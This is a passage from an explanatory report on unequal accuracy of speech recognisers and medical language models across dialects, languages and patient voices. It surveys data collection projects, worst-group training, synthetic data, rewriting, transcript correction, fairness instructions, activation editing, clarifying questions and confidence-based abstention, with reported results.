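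The July change applies only to Title VI, so Youdelman and de Kervor may still be right that Section 1557 also prohibits unintentional discrimination, as they wrote in December 2025. But Section 1557 takes its ban on discrimination by race and national origin from Title VI, so its reach may be open to dispute. Vigorous enforcement is also unlikely, because federal policy is to end disparate-impact liability wherever possible.

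These laws mainly apply to organisations that provide or pay for health care. They usually don't cover someone at home who asks a general chatbot about chest pain, unless the company that runs the chatbot receives federal health funding.

### Data quality in European law

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires training data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the groups on whom the developer intends the system to be used. High-risk systems include those that triage emergency patients or help decide asylum applications, as well as many medical devices. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people ask it about their health.

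The Act's duties on triage and asylum systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, with a later date for medical devices. Even once the duties apply, the phrase "sufficiently representative" will leave much to judgement. A developer could include every group in proportion to its size and still have too few examples from a small group for the system to learn how its members speak.

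## Does training on more representative data fix the problem?

Training a speech recogniser on recordings of people it transcribes poorly usually reduces its errors with them. The measured reductions range from less than a tenth of the errors to more than half, usually with little loss of accuracy for other speakers. There is much less evidence on whether this approach works for text about health. More data of the same kind may also be useless, for example when the labels are wrong.

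### Collecting the missing speech

Three recent projects have recorded speech that training data usually lacks. In one, Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, collected recordings of African American English in partnership with Google, which funds the work, according to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025).

The University of Illinois leads the second, the Speech Accessibility Project, with money from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It records speech from people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or ALS (a disease of the nerves that control muscles), and from people who have had a stroke. The size and terms of the collection are on the project's pages *Conduct research through the project* and *Frequently asked questions*.

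*WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which African universities and companies carried out with Google's support. They asked people to describe pictures in their own language.

| | Howard and Google | Speech Accessibility Project | WAXAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 600 hours from 32 states | 1,090 hours from about 1,130 people | 2,340 transcribed hours from 5,021 people in 19 languages |
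| How people took part | Signed up after community events | Volunteered, for $180 | Gave informed consent |
| Who controls the data | Howard owns it | The University of Illinois manages it | The African partners own it |
| Who can use it | Google, and researchers at historically Black colleges and universities | Anyone who signs an agreement, after the funders | Anyone, under an open licence |

Any company can train on WAXAL, but its contributors have little control over how their recordings are used. The Speech Accessibility Project forbids users of its data from trying to identify participants. Its *FAQ on using our data* says they must also delete a person's recordings if that person withdraws consent and project staff tell them to. Howard has kept the most control over its recordings, but Google's competitors can't use them to improve their speech recognisers until Howard releases them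 more widely.

Privacy laws can also keep people out of training data. The Speech Accessibility Project can't recruit residents of Texas, Washington or its home state of Illinois because of laws there.

Developers can't simply collect the missing speech from their own products. The Howard team found little natural African American English in existing recordings, because many Black users had learned to change how they speak to voice assistants.

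### How far do errors fall?

Howard and Google have not published error rates for a system trained on their corpus. *Evaluating and Improving Commercial ASR Performance on African American Vernacular English*, by Akomoize, Aryal and Washington, describes a Howard project that is fine-tuning speech recognisers on over 200 hours of speech in that dialect. It reports that errors have fallen but does not yet give figures.

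An earlier experiment at Google did measure the effect. Garg, Huo and colleagues (*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, 2023) trained a classifier to detect African American English, then used it with rough location data to select 8.4 million voice queries. A larger recogniser transcribed the queries, and the researchers fine-tuned a smaller one on the queries and transcripts. The smaller recogniser's word error rate fell from 6.5% to 6.0% for African American English and stayed at 5.2% for mainstream speech, which narrowed the gap from 1.3 percentage points to 0.8.

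The gain is modest and may not extend to every speaker. The classifier also chose the test recordings, so the results include few people whose speech it failed to recognise as African American English. The larger recogniser may also have transcribed some of the queries incorrectly, in which case the smaller one learned those errors.

The gains for impaired speech are larger. Entrants in a 2025 contest run by the Speech Accessibility Project cut the word error rate to 8.11%, from 17.82% for an unadapted version of Whisper. For the next contest, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan fine-tuned a public recogniser on about 950 hours of the project's recordings (*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, 2026). Their best entry got 7.8% of characters wrong, compared with 15.3% for the organisers' baseline.

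An average like this shows little about the people whose speech is hardest to recognize. Nguyen and colleagues therefore divided 124 new speakers into four groups by how accurately Whisper transcribed them. On sentences that were not in the training data, fine-tuning removed 20% of the errors for the best-transcribed group and 41% for the worst-transcribed group. But in the worst-transcribed group, the share of characters that were wrong fell from 51.9% to 30.6%, which is still far too high for medical notes that no one checks.

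The same experiment shows how easily a test can make a system look more accurate than it is. When new speakers said sentences that other people had recorded for training, the error rate was 2.6%, compared with 6.4% for sentences not used in training. Some of this difference came from sentence length, since the familiar sentences were often short commands. A recogniser trained on "turn on the lights" may recognise that command but still fail when the same person describes a pain.

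Training a speech recognition model on one person's recordings can further reduce its errors for that person. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber and Kernahan, 2026), 1.4 hours of one speaker's recordings lowered the word error rate to 15.8%, and about 100 hours lowered it to 9.7%. Few people who are ill or tire easily could record 100 hours of speech.

### Nineteen African languages

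Diack and colleagues fine-tuned three models on WAXAL, separately for each language. The average word error rate fell from 123% to 51% for Whisper and from 98% to 43% for Google's Gemma 3n. Rates can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. Meta's MMS, which already covered most of the languages, improved only from 51% to 42%.

These are large gains from a very poor start, but a transcript with four words in ten wrong is still hard to use. Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026), in *WaxalNet*, got better results by using newer models and removing faulty recordings and transcripts. The best model without extra training had an error rate of 52.3%, and the best fine-tuned one had 31.5%. Error rates ranged from 11% in Luganda to 69% in Ikposo. In Lingala, fine-tuning did not improve on the best existing model.

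Data can't make up for every fault in a model's design. Whisper often splits Amharic characters into fragments, and after fine-tuning, over half its Amharic transcripts contained unreadable symbols. Its word error rate was 93%, while Gemma's was 41% with the same recordings.

Olufemi and colleagues also found that when they left a language out of training, recordings of the other 18 were no substitute for its own. WAXAL's only recordings of Hausa, the language in which small models gave such poor health advice, are studio recordings for artificial voices, so speech recognisers for Hausa will need other data.

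### Do other speakers lose out?

Training on more representative data usually causes little loss of accuracy for the people a system already served well. Microsoft used the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings to improve its Azure recogniser by 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability. A product manager said that accuracy on typical speech stayed the same or rose slightly (Speech Accessibility Project (2025)). The announcement doesn't give the underlying error rates.

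Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) provide much better evidence in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*. They added 1,158 hours of impaired speech to the roughly 100,000 hours of other recordings used to train a Google speech recogniser. They also varied the weight of the new recordings, or how often training drew on them. The table shows word error rates.

| Weight of the impaired speech | Mild impairment | Moderate | Severe | Typical American English |
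|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 10.7% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 19.6% | 31.3% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 10.3% | 23.1% | 33.8% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 29.8% | 42.6% | 13.6% |

At the best weight, 0.1, errors fell by about a third at every level of impairment and did not rise for typical speakers. The highest weight also had little effect on typical speakers, but it led to more errors for people with mild impairments than if Google had never added the recordings. The model had probably learned the recorded voices and phrases too closely to recognize new ones well.

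Fine-tuning on a single kind of speech is riskier. After Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on spontaneous speech, its error rate on people reading aloud rose from 36.7% to 42.0% across six languages. One model trained on all 19 languages had an average error rate about one percentage point higher than 19 separate models. With four times as much training, it improved in Tigrinya but got worse in Acholi, which has fewer recordings.

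Judging systems only by the gap between dialects can also favor one that makes more errors on both. When Garg and colleagues fine-tuned only on queries from the southern United States, the gap was at its smallest, 0.6 percentage points. But the error rates were 6.1% for African American English and 5.5% for mainstream speech, both higher than with the full set of queries.

### Training for the worst-off group

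Reweighting changes the weight of a group's examples. A related method, worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), changes the weights as the model learns. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) credits this method to Sagawa and colleagues (2020).

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. If a share p of the examples comes from group A and the rest from group B, the objective is:

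minimise p × loss of A + (1 − p) × loss of B

Worst-group training minimises the largest group loss instead:

minimise max(loss of A, loss of B)

The program keeps a weight for each group. After each batch of examples, it raises the weights of groups with high losses and lowers the others, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the weighted total loss.

Suppose 90% of the examples come from group A, and training could produce any of three models. For simplicity, the table uses error rates as the losses.

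| | Error, group A | Error, group B | Average over all examples | Average with equal weights | Largest group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4% | 30% | **6.6%** | 17% | 30% |
| Model 2 | 8% | 12% | 8.4% | **10%** | 12% |
| Model 3 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% | **11%** |

Each objective selects a different model, marked by the figure in bold. Ordinary training selects model 1, which is wrong nearly a third of the time for group B. Weighting the groups equally selects model 2. Worst-group training selects model 3, although its error for B is only one point lower than model 2's and its error for A is three points higher.

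Among 1,000 users in the same proportions, switching from model 1 to model 3 prevents 19 errors in group B and causes 63 in group A. The formula counts all errors equally, but the switch could still be worthwhile if group B's errors were missed emergencies and group A's were misspelled names.

A developer can soften the method. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty when the weights move away from equality:

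minimise, over the model's parameters, the maximum over the weights of [weighted sum of group losses − λ × distance of the weights from equal]

With the paper's distance measure, each group's weight is proportional to exp(loss / λ). If two groups have losses of 0.30 and 0.04, the group with the higher loss gets 93% of the weight when λ is 0.1, but only 56% when λ is 1. A small λ therefore comes close to pure worst-group training, while a large λ makes the weights nearly equal.

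### What can go wrong

Worst-group training requires a group label for each example, and many datasets don't include one. Broad labels may also hide the people who most need help. In 2020, error rates differed greatly between speakers of African American English in Rochester and Princeville, so a single label for Black speakers would have hidden the high error rate in one place by combining it with the low rate in the other.

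Small groups are also difficult because a large model can memorise a few hundred examples. This drives the group's training loss close to zero, and the program then lowers the group's weight. The model may still have a high error rate on new members of the group, but the training loss no longer reflects it.

The method also assumes that training can correct whatever causes a high loss. If a group's recordings are noisier, or its messages contain less of the information needed, its loss will stay high whatever the model learns. Training will keep favouring that group, which harms others and may not help the group itself.

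Worst-group training relies on comparing losses between groups, but those losses may not be comparable. *CTC-DRO* (2025) tested the plain version of this method on speech in several languages. In one set of languages, the character error rate for the worst language, Cantonese, rose from 66.9% to 105.4%, and the average rose from 19.5% to 38.8%. The paper's own version compares losses on recordings of matched length and changes each group's weight more smoothly, which made training more stable.

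Other studies have both lowered error rates and narrowed the gaps between accents. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) examined 26 groups of accents. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered error rates but left them high for several accents, while a combination of fairness objectives made them lower and more even. Ordinary fine-tuning is sometimes enough, though. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested voice assistants for banking and finance, and found that fine-tuning cut one recogniser's word error rate from 18.2% to 16.1% and narrowed the spread between accent groups from 2.3 points to 1.5.

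### Fairness rules for clinical notes

Similar methods exist for medical text. A developer can add a penalty to the training loss when a model treats groups differently, for example by making errors at a higher rate for one group than another. *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, from the Toronto hospital network UHN, summarises a test of such penalties that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues published in February 2026.

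The study's models predicted patients' race from clinical notes, because medical records often lack this information and researchers need it to check whether a system works equally well for everyone. Fairness rules reduced bias in some models and lowered accuracy in others. A model designed to follow the layered structure of clinical notes was both fairer and more accurate than the rest.

The researchers traced many of the differences between patient groups to how health care providers had written the notes. A fairness rule can even out a model's errors but can't restore a complaint that the doctor never wrote down. The experiment also didn't test whether the models interpreted patients' symptoms correctly. Fairer predictions of race would help researchers find misreadings, but they aren't evidence that the models make fewer of them.

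### A depression screener in Nigerian Pidgin

Fine-tuning can also teach a model what particular phrases mean. Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026), in *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English*, collected 432 spoken answers from Nigerians aged 18 to 40. They based their questions on the PHQ-9 but made them more conversational, for example by asking people to describe a time when they slept restfully.

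Psychologists, linguists and native speakers scored each transcribed answer for severity from 0 to 3, marked it as literal or figurative, and explained the idioms. For example, they took "my head just dey heavy" to mean low energy or mental fatigue. This approach addresses both incomplete data and wrong labels, because people who know the language gave the answers and interpreted them.

After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave the right severity score 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for a small Gemma model and 71.8% for the even smaller Phi-3-mini. The researchers didn't report how the models did before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much the new data helped. GPT-4.1 may already have understood Pidgin well.

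The test set had only 42 answers, and the paper doesn't explain why none of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 42. Even if the figures are right, the screener could be much less accurate with new people. Someone with a fever might also say that their head is heavy and mean it literally.

### Training on simulated patients

Real conversations about mental illness are private and hard to collect, so some developers invent their own. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) used 48,243 invented patients to train a Google model to conduct a first psychiatric interview.

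To vary the patients, a program drew each one's age, background, personality and illness from population statistics, and a language model filled in the rest of the history, including the cultural context. Some patients described distress mainly through physical complaints. Patients could also play down symptoms, exaggerate them or withhold information until the interviewer had earned some trust. Another model scored each interview, and training reinforced the behaviour that scored well.

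In the main test, psychiatrists played the patients in 60 pairs of interviews, each with one interview by the trained model and one by the original. Other psychiatrists, who didn't know which model was which, scored the trained model higher in 76.7% of the pairs. They rated its list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68.3% of interviews, compared with 33.3% for the original.

The researchers also wrote 256 simulated cases designed to provoke dangerous mistakes. The original model failed to treat an emergency as urgent in 30.5% of them, and the trained model still failed in 12.9%. The trained model also left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of a separate set of simulated interviews.

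It is unclear how much the variety of the patients contributed, because Schmidgall and colleagues compared the trained model with an untrained one, not with one trained on more uniform patients. The trained model also asked far more questions, with a median of 60 turns per interview compared with 8. The main results combine all the patients, so we can't tell from them whether the model became better at understanding any particular group.

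The simulation also overstated the benefit. When the same automatic judge scored both kinds of interview on a scale from 0 to 1, training raised the score by 0.34 with simulated patients but only 0.21 with psychiatrists playing the patients. No clinician had individually checked the training patients' diagnoses, and everything was in English and followed American practice.

### What artificial data leaves out

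Artificial speech can supplement a small collection of real recordings. In *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts* (2025), Wagner, Baumann and colleagues adapted a voice generator to imitate impaired speech, which reduced errors by up to about 7% compared with personalised fine-tuning alone. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025), a Hungarian experiment, got its best results from mixing real and artificial impaired speech.

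Real recordings are still better than artificial speech where they exist. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) found that training on artificial speech alone greatly improved recognition, but that real speech gave the lowest error rate overall. A voice generator can produce thousands of new sentences in a known speaker's voice, but it can't supply a way of speaking that was absent from the recordings it learned from.

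Artificial dialect text has the same limitation, and it may be harder to notice. Text generated by applying grammatical rules lacks many everyday phrases. A language model can write more freely, but it learned African American English partly from imitations on the web, so training another model on its output could teach that model the same caricature.

Patients invented by a language model can be unrealistic in what they say as well as how they say it. If the model has never learned how Bangladeshi women describe distress, having it invent 10,000 of them won't help. Artificial data is most useful when the developer already knows what is missing, such as patients who understate their symptoms, and needs many examples of it. Someone from the group should then check whether the examples sound right.

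### When will more data help?

Chen and colleagues' formula, in which a group's error falls towards a floor as its examples increase, suggests a test. Suppose a recogniser gets 30% of a group's words wrong after training on 100 hours of its speech, and the floor is 10%. If β is 0.5, four times as much speech halves the part of the error above the floor:

100 hours: 10% + 20% = 30%

400 hours: 10% + 10% = 20%

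1,600 hours: 10% + 5% = 15%

A developer doesn't know in advance how far more data can lower the error rate for a group, but can train the model on a quarter, half and then all of the group's data and compare the error rates. If errors are still falling at the end, more recordings should help. If they have stopped falling, the problem is probably elsewhere, such as in the model's design or the sound quality.

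The content of the training data matters as well as the amount. Accuracy gaps between accents persisted in late 2025 even though developers were training on far more speech than before. Garg and colleagues got a lower error rate for African American English by training on 3 million southern queries than on 5.5 million queries from large cities, probably because the southern queries contained more of the dialect.

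Sometimes adding training data doesn't improve a model's predictions because the data lacks information about what the model is trying to predict. This may be why training on Black users' own Facebook posts did not improve predictions of their depression. Answers to direct questions might work better than more posts.

Wrong labels are harder to notice, because measured error can keep falling as data is added while the model still misreads people. The algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness needed a new label, and more billing records would not have fixed it. Training on human feedback can fail in a similar way, as it did when it left GPT-3.5 with a hidden prejudice against African American English.

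When a word means different things to different people, new examples solve only part of the problem, because the model also needs a clue to which meaning applies. A patient who writes only "I have tension" gives no such clue, so the chatbot would have to ask what they mean.

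## Can a misreading be prevented or caught while the system is in use?

A hospital that buys a language model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the model's input and check its output. Rewording patients' accounts in clinical language has narrowed the gap in results between patients who speak differently, though it also adds false details. Many output checks rely on the model's own confidence, which can be unreliable for the people it misreads most.

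### One illness in three voices

Exam questions describe patients the way a doctor would. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, tested what happens when patients tell the story themselves. They took 1,000 cases from American medical licensing questions and had a Google model retell each one in three voices. The clinical voice read like a doctor's summary. In the socioeconomic voice, the patient also talked about money and work, and in the cultural voice, the patient spoke of family and tradition and used bodily metaphors. An automatic check confirmed that each retelling contained every original fact. Three physicians read 300 of them and found no fact missing or changed.

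Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the questions. They were wrong 36.5% of the time when the questions were in the clinical voice and 46.2% of the time when they were in the two patient voices, about a quarter more errors for the same illnesses. All 12 models did worse in both patient voices, and accuracy fell no less in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

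One case describes a 53-year-old shopkeeper with Pick's disease, a dementia that affects behaviour and language. In the version written in a clinical voice, he denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. In the version written in a cultural voice, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which Singh and colleagues say is defined by visual hallucinations. They conclude that the models treated the metaphor as a symptom.

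The unusual phrase may have contributed to the mistake, but eight of the 11 models also chose Lewy body dementia in the socioeconomic version of the case, which doesn't use that phrase. In that version, the man says plainly that he "ain't seeing things", and the retelling ends with the complete original case, which also rules out hallucinations.

### Was it the voice?

The patient versions differed from the clinical ones in length and content as well as voice. They averaged 261 and 301 words, compared with 117 for the clinical versions. About half did not give the patient's age as a number, and most added a medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy.

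Singh and colleagues checked these differences one by one. The gap was about the same for shorter and longer retellings, and for cases with hardly any added detail. Where both patient versions gave the age, the gap was 8.5 percentage points instead of 9.6. Among the 106 cases that gave the age and added little, it was 6.5 points. In 84 cases the socioeconomic version included the original text word for word, and the gap was still 6.8 points, so missing facts can't explain it there.

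The remaining differences are that the Google model used a higher randomness setting for the patient voices and wrote them in the first person, but wrote the clinical voice in the third. To isolate the effect of voice, the researchers would need a neutral retelling with the same randomness setting and length, which they have not made. They also had no patients or community members judge the voices. The shopkeeper's complaint that names hide from his tongue "like shy birds in a thicket" sounds more like bad fiction than speech, and the physicians rated the cultural voice the least realistic.

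### Instructions, rewriting and forms

Singh and colleagues then tried to close the gap without changing the models. They asked the models to reason step by step, told them to ignore how the patient described the symptoms, or did both. In two other methods, the model first converted the patient's account into either a prose clinical summary or a form with fixed fields, such as symptoms and medicines, and then answered from that alone.

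The table shows the share of correct answers for 11 of the models. The twelfth, a medical model, could not reliably produce summaries or forms, and its accuracy fell by 38 points when it answered from its own rewriting.

| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | All three voices | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 57.9% | 9.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 61.6% | 9.0 |
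| Instruction to ignore the voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 57.6% | 8.5 |
| Reasoning and instruction | 66.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 7.7 |
| Fixed form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 53.1% | 4.9 |
| Rewriting as a clinical summary | 63.3% | 58.6% | 60.2% | 4.7 |

Reasoning and the instruction together removed about a fifth of the gap, while rewriting halved it. The form narrowed the gap nearly as much as rewriting did, but mainly by making answers in the clinical voice worse. It was also 7.1 points less accurate overall than rewriting and lost more of the facts. This form had no field for home remedies or exposures, so a better one might do less damage. Adding a reasoning agent and medical calculators to the form lowered accuracy further, to 50.8%.

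In the patient voices, the models were about equally accurate with both methods, at 58.6% with rewriting and 58.7% with reasoning plus the instruction. Rewriting left a smaller gap between the clinical and patient voices only because reasoning also improved accuracy in the clinical voice. The researchers point out that the obvious next test is to combine rewriting with step-by-step reasoning.

Some of the benefit of rewriting also came from the exam's original question, which the model received along with its summary. When both patient versions already contained that question, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 points in the other cases.

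Rewriting the account, like translating idioms before analysis, puts it into language the model handles better. The remaining gap seems to come from facts the models dropped while rewriting. Their summaries kept 96% of the facts from accounts in the clinical voice but only 81% to 84% from those in patient voices.

The models also added details that patients had not given. Of the summaries based on patient voices, 34% gave a numerical age the patient had not stated, typically off by eight years. Invented vital signs, laboratory values or doses appeared in 29% of summaries from the socioeconomic voice and 19% from the cultural voice. Each medically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point. The rate of invention depended heavily on the model, ranging from 5% of summaries for one to 39% for another.

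Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians keep the patient's own words in view and that the rewriting step use only values found in the original. Software could catch many of the invented numbers by checking whether each number in the rewritten version appears in the original. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, so it does not directly measure the gap, or the effect of rewriting, in the leading commercial systems.

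### Correcting a transcript

A language model can also correct a speech recogniser's errors. *Accents Still Confuse AI* reports that two versions of Whisper made more errors on clinical texts spoken by non-native speakers of English, and that correction by GPT-4o recovered the lost accuracy. In *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026), GPT-4o reduced errors by about 22% on average.

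*The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested correction on 191 simulated medical conversations from Nigeria, Britain and the United States, with less encouraging results. The table shows word error rates before and after correction by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Speech recogniser | Nigeria | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary | 24.1% → 21.0% | 20.7% → 15.3% | 14.9% → 9.8% |
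| Microsoft Azure | 27.4% → 23.9% | 18.4% → 12.2% | 14.2% → 8.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2% → 12.9% | 9.3% → 10.4% | 6.2% → 9.8% |

Correction helped the two weaker recognisers in every country, but it helped least with the Nigerian conversations. For Canary, the gap between Nigeria and the United States grew from 9.2 to 11.2 points, although both error rates fell. Correction made the most accurate recogniser worse in every country, but its uncorrected transcripts were better than the corrected transcripts of the other two. Choosing a better recogniser therefore reduced errors more than correcting the transcripts of a weaker one.

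Comparisons between countries are rough because the three sets of conversations differ in topics and recordings as well as accents. Even so, correction clearly introduced some errors in medical terms. In the Nigerian conversations, correcting Canary's transcripts removed 44 cases in which one medicine replaced another, but added 12 mentions of medicines that nobody had named. A doctor can easily miss these added errors because the drug names are spelled correctly.

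### Telling a model what to disregard

Some errors come from a label in the record rather than the patient's wording. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) tested whether an added instruction could stop models from reacting to such labels. They wrote two fictional epilepsy cases, one about diagnosis and one about treatment. The patient in the first case was either a male banker from Texas or an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothing, with the same seizures and test results in both versions.

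Six leading models answered each version ten times, with and without an instruction to remove irrelevant facts before deciding. Without the instruction, the models diagnosed epilepsy in 58% of answers about the banker and 13% of answers about the woman. The instruction narrowed this gap from 45 to 27 percentage points, and the gap in treatment from 25 to 8. Overall accuracy rose in both cases.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. With the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro went from 0 to 10 correct diagnoses out of 10 for the woman. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 3 to 0, but still diagnosed the banker correctly every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had no gap in diagnosis without the instruction, because it missed epilepsy in both patients every time.

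With only two cases, the trial can't show that the instruction works for other illnesses, however many times the models answer them. The patients also differed in sex, nationality and wealth at once. The instruction had a larger effect here than the similar one in Singh and colleagues' study, possibly because a label such as "undocumented" is easier to ignore than a way of talking that runs through every sentence. The model also has to identify which details are irrelevant, and a patient's job or a home remedy sometimes explains the illness.

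An instruction that works in a simple test may fail in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found this with job applications. Leading models treated applicants of different races and sexes about equally when told not to discriminate. But when the researchers added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The differences favoured Black and female applicants, but the result is still a concern for medicine, because a bias that appears with a few extra details is hard to test for in advance.

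### Editing the model's internal signals

Karvonen and Marks then intervened inside the models, in the lists of numbers that represent a text. The researchers averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction that represents race. They did the same for gender. When the model read a new application, a program moved its numbers to the midpoint along that direction:

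edited numbers = original numbers − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If Black applicants average 4 on this line and White applicants average 2, the method sets every application to 3 and leaves the rest of the model's information about the applicant unchanged. This kept differences in interview rates below 2.5% in every test, and the model usually lost little general ability.

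A similar idea worked less well with hospital notes. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) found a signal in two small Google models that responded to "African American" but also to cocaine use and incarceration. Turning it up made the models far more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent. Turning it down helped when the researchers asked a model to invent patients who abused cocaine. The share of Black patients fell from 88% to 46%, compared with 64% when they used an instruction instead.

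Switching off the race signals barely changed the answers on more realistic tasks, such as finding evidence of an illness in a patient's notes. Simply telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of five tests, the reverse of the result for job applications. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex notes, information about race mixes with medical information. The methods and models also differed, so neither approach is clearly better.

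Gender seems easier to isolate than race. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) could reliably switch the gender of the patients a model invented, but could change their race only to a degree. They used this method to expose bias by checking whether a model's assessment of depression risk changed with the patient's identity.

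Editing requires access to the model's internal numbers, which users of commercial chatbots generally don't have. It also doesn't help a patient whose words the model doesn't understand, and it could do harm when a word's meaning depends on the speaker's background.

### Asking before answering

A chatbot that is unsure what a patient means can ask, as a doctor can. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) put a program between the patient and the chatbot to choose the questions. The program lists the diagnoses that fit the patient's message, uses a map of medical knowledge to find what would tell them apart, and asks the patient about that.

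The researchers hid some symptoms in 1,034 cases and tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When the models answered directly, their first choice was in the right group of diagnoses 27% to 46% of the time. With the program's questions, this rose to 79% to 81%. Having a model rephrase the message first made little difference, because rephrasing can't supply a symptom the patient left out.

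Asking questions also helped most models judge whether a food was safe for a patient with an undisclosed condition. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 42 of 186 unsafe foods to be safe when it answered directly, 70 after rephrasing, and 6 after questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro approved more unsafe foods after questions, 26 instead of 5, but it also rejected fewer safe ones.

Two other projects report gains. *MedClarify* (2026) picks the question likely to reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis and improved accuracy by up to about 27 points. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) used signs of uncertainty inside the model to detect unclear questions, and accuracy rose when clear versions replaced them.

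These tests took place under close to ideal conditions. *Mind the Ambiguity* used the clear version in place of a user's reply, and Abbasian and colleagues simulated the patients' answers and built the cases so that the missing facts were necessary. Real users may misunderstand the question or give up. The cases also tested missing facts rather than misunderstood words. If a patient says "I have tension", a useful question would offer the possible meanings, such as worry, low mood or a headache. A model that assigns high confidence to the wrong meaning may not ask, so developers may need to list phrases that should always prompt a question.

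### Reading the interpretation back

The system can also state what it has understood and let the user correct it. The patient whose heart had been heavy since she stopped her tablets might see the message "You stopped taking your antidepressant, and you have felt sad since then. Is that right?" She would notice if the system had written "started" instead of "stopped" or mentioned chest pain.

When a system asks a patient to confirm what it understood, repeating her own words can hide a misreading. If she said her heart is heavy and the system only repeats that, she will agree whether it has recorded sadness or heart disease. Translation can hide an error in the same way. If the system translates an idiom literally into English and then literally back, the result will look correct to the person who said it.

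The errors in *Same Illness, Different Voice* suggest which mistakes patients could catch. Most people would spot a wrong age, but few know what their last blood test showed, and people rarely notice what a summary leaves out. A patient's agreement is also weak evidence that a summary is accurate if the patient trusts the machine, as some participants did in the British experiment with chatbots.

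### Declining when unsure

When its confidence is low, a system can also decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Confidence is usually the probability the model gives its own answer, and the developer sets a threshold below which the model must decline. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

A model's confidence may not be accurate for a group that is rare in the training data, so a check that relies on it can miss misreadings. Take the earlier example of a word that means distress in 80% of its uses by group A and 20% by group B. A model that can't distinguish the groups and is trained mostly on group A learns that the word means distress 74% of the time, so it reports 74% confidence for everyone. That is slightly too low for group A and far too high for group B, for whom the answer is right only 20% of the time. A system that accepts any answer with at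 least 70% confidence would accept all of these answers.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this kind of failure in tests on photographs, X-rays and text. Having the model decline uncertain cases raised average accuracy in all five datasets, but often did little for the worst-served group. In one text task, when the model answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. In a hair-colour task, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model declined more cases. Declining cases helped every group when the researchers first evened out accuracy by training the model to do better on its worst-served group.

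A similar pattern appears across languages. *XDecideBench* (2026) describes confidence thresholds chosen to keep errors near 5% in English. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same thresholds gave error rates of 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French, and higher rates in languages with less text on the web. On a second task, errors stayed near 5%, but only 10.8% of one model's decisions met the threshold in Swahili, compared with 46.8% in English. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), a model's error rate on the half of cases it was surest of was 8% in English and 29% in Urdu.

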